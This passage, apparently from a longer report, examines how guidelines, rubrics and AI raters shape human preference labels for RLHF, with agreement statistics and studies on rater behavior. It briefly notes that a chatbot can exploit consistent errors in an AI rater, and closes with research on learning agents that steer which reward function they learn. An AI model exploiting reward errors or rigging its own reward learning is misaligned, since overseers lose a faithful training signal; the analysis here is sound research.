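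Meta's practice tests used English examples, even for people who would judge other languages. Passing therefore showed that a rater understood the guidelines, but not that the rater could apply them in another language, for example to judge politeness in Thai. For that ability, the researchers relied on native speakers and on expert raters who provided gold labels in their own languages.

### Supervision after the test

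Training continued while raters worked. Meta's researchers held two or three question sessions a week for expert raters and one a week for the others. Raters could record difficult cases in a shared log. The researchers also compared ratings from the outside company with those from the experts to find systematic mistakes.

In the Polish project, senior reviewers checked samples from each batch. They looked for extreme scores, too many ties, signs of fatigue and inconsistent use of the criteria. Depending on the problem, they sent the rater feedback, asked for an explanation or noted a gap in the guidelines. Raters could skip confusing cases, up to a limit of 5 percent for scores and 40 percent for rankings. Only specially trained staff saw prompts about toxic or controversial subjects.

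Removing raters can raise agreement as much as training them. If nine raters put truthfulness first and one puts helpfulness first, dismissing that one rater raises agreement without changing how anyone chooses. If a developer reports only the final agreement rate, readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from training.

If a team revises its guidelines halfway through a project, for example by telling raters to care less about length, the earlier and later labels reflect different ways of scoring responses. Pooling them has the same effect as pooling labels from raters who weigh qualities differently. The team can relabel the early pairs, discard them or at least record which version of the guidelines each label followed.

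According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer buying preference labels first agrees with the data company on a detailed document that covers priorities and unusual cases. The company then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks for a contract worth around $500,000. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, they hope to see the labels improving the model.

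### When the guidelines describe two different scores

Even a detailed process can produce labels that don't fit a single score. Kocoń and colleagues collected most of their data by asking raters to rank four answers. They told raters to judge correctness and helpfulness first, and to use fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length only to separate answers that were otherwise close.

For a smaller part of the data, raters gave individual answers scores on all seven qualities. The team averaged the seven scores and treated the answer with the higher average as the better one. These two procedures can disagree:

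| Answer | Correctness | Helpfulness | Each of the other five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.57 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Raters who ranked these answers would put A first, but the averaging rule favors B. Each answer in a pair also had a different rater, so an answer could lose because its rater was stricter. Only about 4 percent of the project's pairs (2,307 of 57,374) came from averaged scores, so the effect on the learned preferences was probably small.

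This mistake is easy to miss because each procedure looks reasonable by itself. Measuring agreement among people who use the same procedure wouldn't reveal it either. A team could find it by having some raters both rank and score the same answers.

### Rubrics that people and models can apply

A rubric makes the guidelines more explicit by splitting the judgment into criteria, often with a description of each score. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote five-point rubrics for fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy. For local factual accuracy, an answer gets the lowest score if it is "grossly incorrect or misleading" and the highest if it is accurate and complete, with useful extra detail.

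Even these rubrics leave some trade-offs open. An answer can be accurate but leave out something important, and the rater has to decide which part of the rubric's description matters more. The middle score for fluency includes the line "Merits may balance out failures", without specifying which merits or how many failures.

A rubric also can't direct raters' attention to a quality it omits. In one of MENLO's published examples, a user asks in Danish how to read tiny writing on a wrist during an exam. Raters gave a 2 to an answer that refused to help with cheating and a 4 to one that offered practical tips. None of the four qualities covers whether an answer helps someone cheat. A developer who trained a chatbot on these scores alone would reward it for helping, even if every rater had followed the rubric.

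It is difficult to include every relevant quality in the guidelines because their writers may not know what influences raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that people tend to favor longer answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with them. If the guidelines don't mention length, raters' preference for long answers can affect the learned score even though no one chose to reward length.

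Developers can also have a language model rate answers using a rubric. In Constitutional AI, a similar method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, and a model applies them when it compares answers. Coyne notes that the list gives developers more specific control than a broad instruction to avoid harm, but the model still interprets the words using what it learned from its training text.

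An AI rater doesn't get tired or forget to consult the guidelines. It may still apply them badly, and Whitehouse and colleagues measured how much a rubric helps. They asked eight language models from 2024 and 2025 to score pairs of answers, then checked whether the scores put the same answer ahead as people's ratings did, or produced a tie when people's ratings did. The average share of matches was:

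| How the model saw the answers | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Both together | 55.8% | 56.8% |

Showing the model both answers made far more difference than the rubric did. Perhaps a second answer gives the model a clearer standard than a written description of "good" and "excellent". Newer models may follow rubrics more closely, but this result is a reason to test an AI rater before relying on detailed instructions alone.

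The rubric could still change individual labels. In one example, GPT-4.1 compared two appeals for money to treat a sick dog. It gave both a 5 for fluency without the rubric, but gave one a 4 and the other a 5 with it. A learner would have treated the first result as a tie and the second as a preference.

Training the models helped more than the rubric did. The researchers rewarded models for matching people's ratings, and the best model reached 62.6 percent agreement. They then used a small trained model to provide the reward for training a chatbot. When people compared the chatbot's answers from before and after training, in ten languages, they rated the new answers higher 56 percent of the time and the old ones higher 35 percent.

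People rated the improvement at 0.36 points on the five-point scale. A different AI rater, trained on the same human ratings, put it at 0.86 points for the same ten languages. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI raters may favor a "stylistic caricature" of how native speakers write. A chatbot can learn to exploit a consistent error like this.

### What developers keep private

OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, and the Polish and Meta teams published many of their criteria. Such openness is unusual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It also notes that outsiders don't know how the developers of the latest models divide the work between human and AI raters.

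Without those details, outsiders can't check whether a developer's raters followed one score, how many people failed the tests, or whether the guidelines changed during the project. They also can't repeat the labeling with different instructions, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of a model's behavior comes from the raters' guidelines.

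## What guidelines change in the labels and the learned reward

Guidelines can make raters agree more with one another, bring their labels closer to what the designers intended, and improve the reward function or chatbot trained on those labels. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If designers instructed raters to pick the longer answer every time, the raters would agree almost perfectly and follow the rule exactly, but a chatbot trained on their labels would write needlessly long answers.

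### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess between two answers agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

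Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare long research reports written by AI agents. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. With two options chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

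Kappa was 0.50 for questions about law and 0.35 for those about the arts. Kappa also depends on which pairs a project selects. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. The same experts with the same instructions would have agreed more on easier pairs.

### What 71 percent agreement implies for a reward model

Two extreme cases show that 71.4 percent is the lowest that the upper bound on accuracy could be for a model trained on these labels. Lv and colleagues treat it as the practical upper bound, which would leave their best model little room for improvement, since it already predicted the experts' majority choice 65.7 percent of the time.

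In the first case, the experts all see the same winner in 43 percent of pairs and choose at random in the rest. They then agree about 71.4 percent of the time (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5). Even a perfect model can't predict the random choices, so it also matches the majority only about 71.4 percent of the time.

In the second case, one report in every pair is better, and each expert picks it with probability 0.827. Two experts again agree 71.4 percent of the time, because 0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714. But a model that always picks the better report would match a single expert 83 percent of the time and the majority of three experts 92 percent of the time.

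In both cases, three experts would be unanimous on about 57 percent of pairs, close to the 57.8 percent that Lv and colleagues observed, so three labels per pair can't distinguish the cases. Ten labels on each of a few hundred pairs probably could. Without those labels, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71 to 92 percent, and a team that assumed the lower figure might stop improving its model too early.

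Accuracy also undervalues a good reward model on pairs where both labels are equally likely. The model should give the two behaviors nearly equal rewards, but it will still predict only about half of the labels correctly.

### One view or many

Whether disagreement among raters is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, every rater applies one specified view, which suits a social media company enforcing its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, as in a survey.

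A disagreement under prescriptive guidelines means a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, but under descriptive guidelines it may reflect a real difference in belief, so a low kappa there isn't evidence of careless work. Descriptive labels also require many more raters. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected judgments from 641 people on 15 examples. They warn that projects that follow neither approach get labels that neither represent a range of views nor consistently reflect one.

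A learner that fits one score for all raters is suited to prescriptive labels, but Anthropic's loose instructions in 2022 were largely descriptive.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines matter by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question and instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
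| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made a large difference, while the more formal question and short definition made none. This is good evidence that guidelines can get raters to apply a shared standard, though the researchers did not train a model on the labels.

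The first group agreed slightly more often than Lv and colleagues' experts, but its kappa, 0.20, was less than half as high. That implies chance agreement of about 67 percent, which happens when roughly four-fifths of labels fall into one category. Raw agreement rates from different projects are therefore hard to compare.

Revising instructions after trial runs also seems to help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, reports that all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct 61 percent of the time with the earlier instructions and 75 percent with the revised ones. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

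### Agreement with the designers

People without special training can learn to apply a rubric much as its authors do. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, gave two people recruited online descriptions of the scores, worked examples and a comprehension check. They scored 191 responses on three scales, and their average scores matched the authors' with kappas of 0.82 to 0.90, using a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Nobody scored the responses without the rubric, so the study doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the rubric.

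Designers sometimes get agreement by selecting the data. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) scored legal answers automatically, had a person check each resulting preference against a rubric, and kept only the pairs where the person agreed. The labels in the finished dataset match the rubric because this filtering removed those that didn't.

A rubric can also do worse than a simple comparison. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practicing lawyers from the same pool scored the documents with detailed rubrics and compared them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order much better (an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubrics) and took less than half the time.

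The gap is smaller for individual judgments. Comparisons favored the intended winner 66.9 percent of the time, versus 54.2 percent for rubric scores. The correlations combine many judgments, which magnifies a modest advantage. The result also depends on how the researchers created the quality differences. They varied the model's prompts, but legal experts had written the rubrics earlier to check for specific content. If the weaker documents were worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover, lawyers who followed the rubrics would have missed the difference.

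### What principles leave to the rater

A list of principles often doesn't determine which answer is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom that raters have to decide. To measure it, they check which of two answers each principle favors, if any, and sort the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
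- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

In one conflict between principles, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One reply offers to help fix the résumé, which fits the principle "be helpful" better. The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done what it claims, which fits the principle "prioritize common good" better. The human rater chose the second reply, but the label doesn't record why.

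Buyl and colleagues studied 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets of human comparisons. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public. GPT-4o judged each pair by each principle separately.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. When they agreed on the better answer, human raters still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness", but the term is too strong for what they measured. The raters had never seen the principles, so they weren't disobeying them. The principles also count as agreeing when one minor principle favors an answer and the other twenty favor neither. And if the favored answer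 is only 0.9 points better, a rater who shares the principles and follows the logistic rule will pick the other one 29 percent of the time.

GPT-4o defined the consensus, so when it chose the better answer overall, it went against that consensus less than 1 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3 percent of the time on HH-RLHF, and DeepSeek-V3 15.6 percent. The measure therefore partly reflects how closely a rater agrees with GPT-4o.

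The two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF opposed the consensus about 22 percent of the time. Raters' random slips probably explain little of this, because training on thousands of labels should mostly average them out. Some of the opposition comes from the models' own error, since they predicted only about 75 percent of held-out labels. The rest suggests that raters consistently cared about something that the principles, or GPT-4o's reading of them, left out.

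When principles conflict, the labels show which ones raters put first. Buyl and colleagues count how often raters chose the answer that each principle favors, then use the logistic curve to fit a weight to each principle. In HH-RLHF, no principle took priority in every conflict, but raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little weight to being helpful or obedient, or to protecting free speech.

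The two reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did, reversing the order of 14 to 21 percent of the possible pairs of principles in HH-RLHF. Chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 44 to 71 percent, no better than before training. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass raters' priorities on to the chatbot. However, they tested the chatbots by asking which of two answers was better, while RLHF had trained the chatbots to write answers. A chatbot could therefore write as the raters preferred and still judge answers poorly.

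Longer guidelines still leave some comparisons to someone's judgment. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where none applies but creates more conflicts, while making principles narrower does the reverse. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that someone still has to settle the remaining cases, whether through instructions to raters, rules for breaking ties or the way a project combines labels. A reader can't tell from the final labels who settled these cases or how. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each label, which would at least show a team where its guidelines conflict.

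### Tests that go on to train a model

Few controlled studies change the guidelines and then train a model on the resulting labels. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign raters to different guidelines, have them label the same pairs, and train a reward model on each set of labels. The experiment with the apartment building's pet code came close to this design, but it trained classifiers instead of reward models and changed the question along with the instructions.

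The nearest test with chatbot comparisons and human raters is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same raters checked three sets of existing comparisons, each with a different amount of help. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on several standard tests:

| What raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
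| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines written for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The guidelines for each pair added 0.7 points. Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by 0.6 points before any relabeling, so a gain this small could easily be chance. The full protocol produced a clearer gain, but it let raters look up facts and have code run. Much of its benefit may have come from better information about the answers rather than clearer instructions on how to weigh them.

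*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions given to an AI rater, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which judged the same set of answers under each version. The researchers then trained a chatbot directly on 30,000 of the resulting preferences. Before training, the chatbot's average score across five benchmarks was 34.0.

| What the AI rater did | Chatbot's average score |
|---|---|
| Compared two answers without guidelines | 41.5 |
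| Compared them with general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Compared them with general guidelines and explained its choice | 41.2 |
| Compared them with detailed guidelines for the task and explained its choice | 40.3 |
| Scored one answer at a time without guidelines | 43.5 |

General guidelines made almost no difference, and detailed ones seemed to do slight harm. He and colleagues suspect that the checklists narrowed what the AI rater considered. The 0.9-point drop is weak evidence of harm, though, because scores fell on only three of the five benchmarks and rose slightly on the other two. The detailed guidelines may also have been poor, since another language model wrote them.

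Scoring answers separately worked best in this test, but in Meta's MENLO project, AI raters matched people's judgments better when they saw both answers together. Both results could be right, because the two projects measured different outcomes.

Lv and colleagues tested rubrics as a direct source of reward. They trained a language model to write a rubric for each research question, rewarding it when the rubric put the report that experts preferred ahead of the other. This reverses the usual order, since the labels shape the guidelines. They then used different rubrics to train the same AI research agent, with another model applying the criteria:

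| Rubric | Matched experts' choices | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | | 41.8 |
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by the model trained on experts' choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric predicted experts' choices no better than chance, although its criteria came from people. Rubrics written for each question did better, and those learned from experts' choices led to by far the best agent. But agreement with experts didn't reliably predict how much the agent would improve. Replacing the general rubric with GPT-5's raised agreement by 12 points but the agent's score by only 0.5, while the next 5 points of agreement came with a 5.9-point gain in score. AI judges assigned the final scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have preferred the reports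 to the same degree.

### Errors that guidelines introduce

Raters can pick up patterns from the examples in guidelines that the designers didn't mean to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which workers had written questions or other text after reading instructions with examples. On average, 72.7 percent of the examples shared one obvious pattern, such as starting with "How long", and 60.5 percent of the items workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset, about 36 percent of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60 percent of the collected questions.

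The pattern could have come from the task itself, so Parmar and colleagues collected new items for two of the datasets without showing examples. The pattern became much less common, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least part of the problem.

This instruction bias also affected the trained models. On a dataset of questions about numbers in a text, a model trained only on items with the pattern scored 75.7 on test items with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. The gap was usually much smaller when training included both kinds of items. Items without the pattern may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

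These workers were writing text, and raters who compare two answers have less opportunity to copy. But if the better answer in every example happens to be the longer one, raters may still conclude that length matters. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. Adding more examples may not help by itself, since the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had used relatively many examples.

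Rubrics can also favor whatever is easy to check. According to *SoliReward* (2025), a project that rated AI-generated videos with yes-or-no checklists reached about 89 percent agreement, but its reward could take only a limited set of values and ranked videos less finely. Suppose raters check whether an answer cites a source, states a conclusion and mentions a risk. A brilliant answer and a mediocre one can both get three out of three, in which case raters will agree perfectly and the learner will treat the two answers as equally good.

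Raters may also apply a criterion where it is irrelevant. In one comparison that Buyl and colleagues published, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. Five principles, including respect for human rights, favored the reply that the human rater chose. GPT-4o judged that the other reply better followed the rule against posing as a professional adviser, although the user hadn't asked for advice. That one judgment turned a consensus into a conflict, and it would have counted as much as respect for human rights in a scheme that weighted every principle equally.

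## Whether steered labels are still evidence of what raters value

Researchers can get raters to follow a rule closely and still learn little about what the raters value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond to this worry by distinguishing a rater's reward function from how the rater uses it to choose. They aim to change only how raters choose, so that a rater's labels may change while the reward function stays the same.

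In the coin example, if a coin is worth 1 to the rater, segment B has a partial return of −1 and segment A has −3. If coins are worth nothing to the rater, both segments have a partial return of −3. Raters who have learned to judge by partial return will pick B 88 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Although they all follow the same rule, their labels still reveal what coins are worth to them.

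Steered labels are evidence of what raters value only if raters with different values still give different answers. An instruction can remove those differences, just as telling everyone to record their weight as 70 kilograms would produce numbers that match perfectly but don't depend on what anyone weighs.

### Values assigned for an afternoon

The grid experiments could not test this, because the researchers assigned the values and scored the learned rewards against the ones they had taught.

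If a rater had felt sorry for the sheep, or thought that circling over a coin looked silly, any label based on that opinion would have counted as an error. Training that suppressed such opinions completely would have made the results look better. The experiments therefore show that people can apply a rule to rewards they have just learned, but not what happens to values they already hold.

A small change to the design would test part of the claim. Researchers could teach half the raters that a coin is worth 1 and the other half that it is worth nothing, then train everyone to use the same rule. If the learner recovered two different rewards for coins, the training would have preserved a known difference between raters. The values would still be assigned, though, and people may give up an assigned value more easily than one of their own.

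### Following a rule without agreeing with it

After the training experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reminded raters of the rule they had learned, for example that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far. They then asked the raters how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

| Group | Agreement with the rule | Labels that followed it |
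|---|---|---|
| Partial return, delivery task | 4.2 | 75.5% |
| Regret, delivery task | 6.3 | 75.4% |
| Partial return, space task | 4.8 | 86.3% |
| Regret, space task | 6.6 | 72.6% |

How closely raters follow a rule is a poor guide to whether they agree with it. The group that agreed most with its rule followed it no better than untrained raters did, and the group that followed its rule most closely was one of the two that agreed less.

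The scores of 4.2 and 4.8 are a problem for the defense if a label is supposed to record which path the rater thinks is better. A rater who picks B because of the lesson but thinks A is the better path has given a label that doesn't match their opinion.

There is still a reasonable defense of these labels. The trained raters answered "which path has the highest score so far?" rather than "which path is better?", and that question has a correct answer whatever they think of scores. A shopper can accurately report which of two coats is cheaper while thinking the other is the better buy, and a learner designed to infer prices can use that report. A learner that assumes partial return can use the raters' labels in the same way. Problems arise if someone later reuses the labels as judgments of which path is better overall.

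The survey is weak evidence about endorsement. Each group had only ten people, who had just spent a session learning what the researchers wanted. Raters could also have read "How often did you agree" as "how often would you have picked the same path anyway". Still, the gap of 2.1 points in the delivery task is large compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 1.3. The gap also fits the finding that untrained raters lean toward regret.

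### More agreement and less evidence

Guidelines are riskier than the grid lessons because they often specify which qualities raters should prefer. Suppose half of a project's raters have values that lead them to pick answer A over answer B 80 percent of the time, while the other half's values lead them to pick A 30 percent of the time. The team then adds an instruction that favors A, and all the raters pick A 95 percent of the time.

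Before the instruction, raters picked A 55 percent of the time overall, so two raters chosen at random agreed with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50 percent. Afterward they agreed with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90 percent, which is a large improvement by the usual measure of label quality, agreement between raters.

The likelihood ratio measures what a label reveals about the person who gave it. It is the probability of the answer from someone in the first group divided by its probability from someone in the second:

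$$\text{before: } \frac{0.80}{0.30} \approx 2.7 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.95}{0.95} = 1$$

Suppose an unknown rater is equally likely to belong to either group. If the rater answers A before the instruction, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50 to 73 percent. The same answer given after the instruction leaves the probability at 50 percent, as would a thousand such labels.

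Conformance also appears to rise. Suppose that under the team's target model, everyone shares the score in the guidelines, which puts A ahead by 2.94 and so predicts A 95 percent of the time. The average loss under that model falls from 1.38 to 0.20. Under the raters' own rewards, the average loss would rise from 0.56 to 0.73, but outside a laboratory nobody knows those rewards, so nobody can calculate that figure.

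A learner that fits one score for everyone will now estimate that A is better by 2.94. A is better by only 1.39 under the first group's values, and B is better by 0.85 under the second group's. The learned reward therefore overstates A's advantage even for the group that prefers A.

A different intervention could do the reverse. If the raters had been misreading the answers, a clearer display might lead the first group to pick A 95 percent of the time and the second group 10 percent:

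| | First group picks A | Second group picks A | Two raters agree | A rater repeats the same answer | Likelihood ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 50% | 63% | 2.7 |
| After the instruction | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| After the clearer display | 95% | 10% | 50% | 86% | 9.5 |

The display makes each choice of A much stronger evidence of what the rater values, but it does not change agreement between raters. A team that judged interventions by agreement would therefore reject it.

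Under prescriptive guidelines, a team only wants raters to apply the team's standard, so it doesn't matter whether the labels are evidence of what the raters value. But it would be a mistake to describe a reward learned from those labels as the raters' own.

### Preferences that people form while answering

In the examples so far, raters had values before anyone asked them a question. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people always do. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, Paul Slovic's 1995 work on "the construction of preference" holds that people build a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. One result is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses A over B but rates B higher on a scale.

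In a more extreme case from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated so weakly on several issues that many respondents seemed to have no opinion at all. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which do contain some information because they reflect considerations that the person cares about but weighs differently from one occasion to the next.

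To look for both, they searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which the same rater had scored the same or very similar material more than once. Raters in these datasets had scored chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts on 100-point scales.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same answer to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the rater may have applied a different standard each time.

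Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms allowed a test of how wording affects harm scores. The researchers judged the prompts in each pair equivalent, but 16.7 percent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would.

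The 44 cases are a small sample that the researchers chose because the scores disagreed, so the share of non-attitudes among them is not the share in the dataset. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether the content gave anyone a basis for a preference. The link between consistency and severity could be partly arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

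Removing inconsistent raters is also a kind of steering. If those raters are more lenient, removing them discards much of the lenient opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether such filtering improves reward models. They also could not have screened these raters out in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

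### What is left to preserve

If people form preferences while they answer, the claim that steering changes only how they express those preferences is hard to interpret, because there may be no finished reward function for an intervention to leave unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they cite work that treats labels as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences. But their defense depends on raters consulting a fixed reward function.

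Supporters of steering can reply that if every question helps to form the answer, "Which path do you prefer?" is no more neutral than any other, so a team may as well choose its question deliberately. This is a good argument against treating unsteered labels as the truth. But some questions are still better than others, because they bring to mind more of what a person cares about.

For example, a rater comparing two robot movements might pick the slower one 90 percent of the time when thinking about safety and 30 percent of the time when thinking about convenience. If a plain question brings each to mind half the time, the rater picks the slower movement 60 percent of the time, and the learner estimates its advantage as 0.4. A question that mentions safety raises the estimate to 2.2. Both sets of answers reflect considerations the rater has, but the second leaves out convenience. If the learner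 treated the second set as the rater's whole view, the resulting robot would be too slow for this rater.

Even if a person has no fixed reward function, an intervention can still preserve the range of considerations they would bring to the choice across reasonable ways of asking. But sometimes a rater has no view to preserve (a non-attitude), for example about which of two greetings is better. Telling the rater which to prefer then destroys no evidence, but it does produce consistent labels that look like evidence. Instructions will probably have their largest effect on these comparisons, because raters have no opinion to set against them.

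### People who know they are training an AI

People may answer even a plain question differently if they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some players that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

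According to WashU's account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They did this whether or not they stood to benefit from the AI's training. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 players, with payouts of $1 to $6.

A learner that treated these choices as the players' usual preferences would overestimate how much people will pay for fairness in ordinary life. If a player normally accepts a stingy offer 60 percent of the time but only 40 percent when training an AI, the learner will infer that the player prefers getting nothing to accepting the offer.

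Whether that is an error depends on whether the project wants to know how people bargain for themselves or how they think an AI should bargain. For RLHF, the second may well be the better target. But raters usually know that they are training a system, so even a control group that answers a plain question does not show how people would behave without that knowledge.

The reason for the change is not clear. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, cautioned that the players may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment might have brought out a tendency to reject unfair offers. In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some players that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. A calculating player would have accepted unfair offers, both to take the money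 and to teach the AI to accept such offers later. Players rejected them instead, which suggests that they followed their intuition about fairness rather than planning ahead.

The result that least fits the bathroom-scale comparison comes from the 2024 study. Treiman and colleagues invited players back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything, but those who had trained an AI before kept playing in the changed way. The researchers interpret this as a habit. The players may not have come to value fairness more, but the result shows that a change in how people choose can outlast the reason for it. Nobody has tested whether raters trained to judge by partial return keep using that rule outside the labeling task.

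### How labeling changes raters

Labeling can change raters even when they are given no rule about what to prefer. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed 25 people who labeled AI-written dialogues for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery. The raters were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

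On average, raters kept only 65 percent of their original technique labels in the second round, although the total number of labels hardly changed. They kept 74.5 percent of their flattery labels but only 40.8 percent of those for "liking", a vaguer technique. They often replaced broad labels with more specific ones. They also became faster and more certain, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

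Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a significant change. It rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others. Confidence grew more clearly than agreement did, so a team that took confidence as a sign of better labels could be mistaken.

Markiewicz and colleagues think the raters became more competent, and they point to language models that learned from the labels. A model's predictions scored 0.521 for overlap with the raters' labels on the main set when it learned from 30 first-round examples, and 0.536 when it learned from 30 last-round examples. But this comparison is biased toward the later labels. After the first round, the raters had a session to clear up questions, and they labeled both the last round and the main set after that session. The same people also supplied the test labels, so a model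 could score higher because the raters had settled into shared habits, whether or not those habits were more accurate.

Most of these changes look like learning rather than a change of values. Someone who has learned to tell flattery from other techniques may apply that distinction according to the same values as before. But the effects extended beyond the task. In interviews, raters said they noticed manipulation in everyday conversations, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers. A before-and-after test of an intervention therefore needs a control group that does the same amount of labeling.

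### When someone can choose what the learner will learn

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a precise account of how a process meant to learn a reward function can stop doing so. They study an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Because the agent's actions affect what it learns, it may be able to steer itself toward a reward that is easy to get.

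Their main example is a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. The child may ask either parent, but not both.

| How the parents answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
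| Each answers at random, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother always says banker, the father always says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

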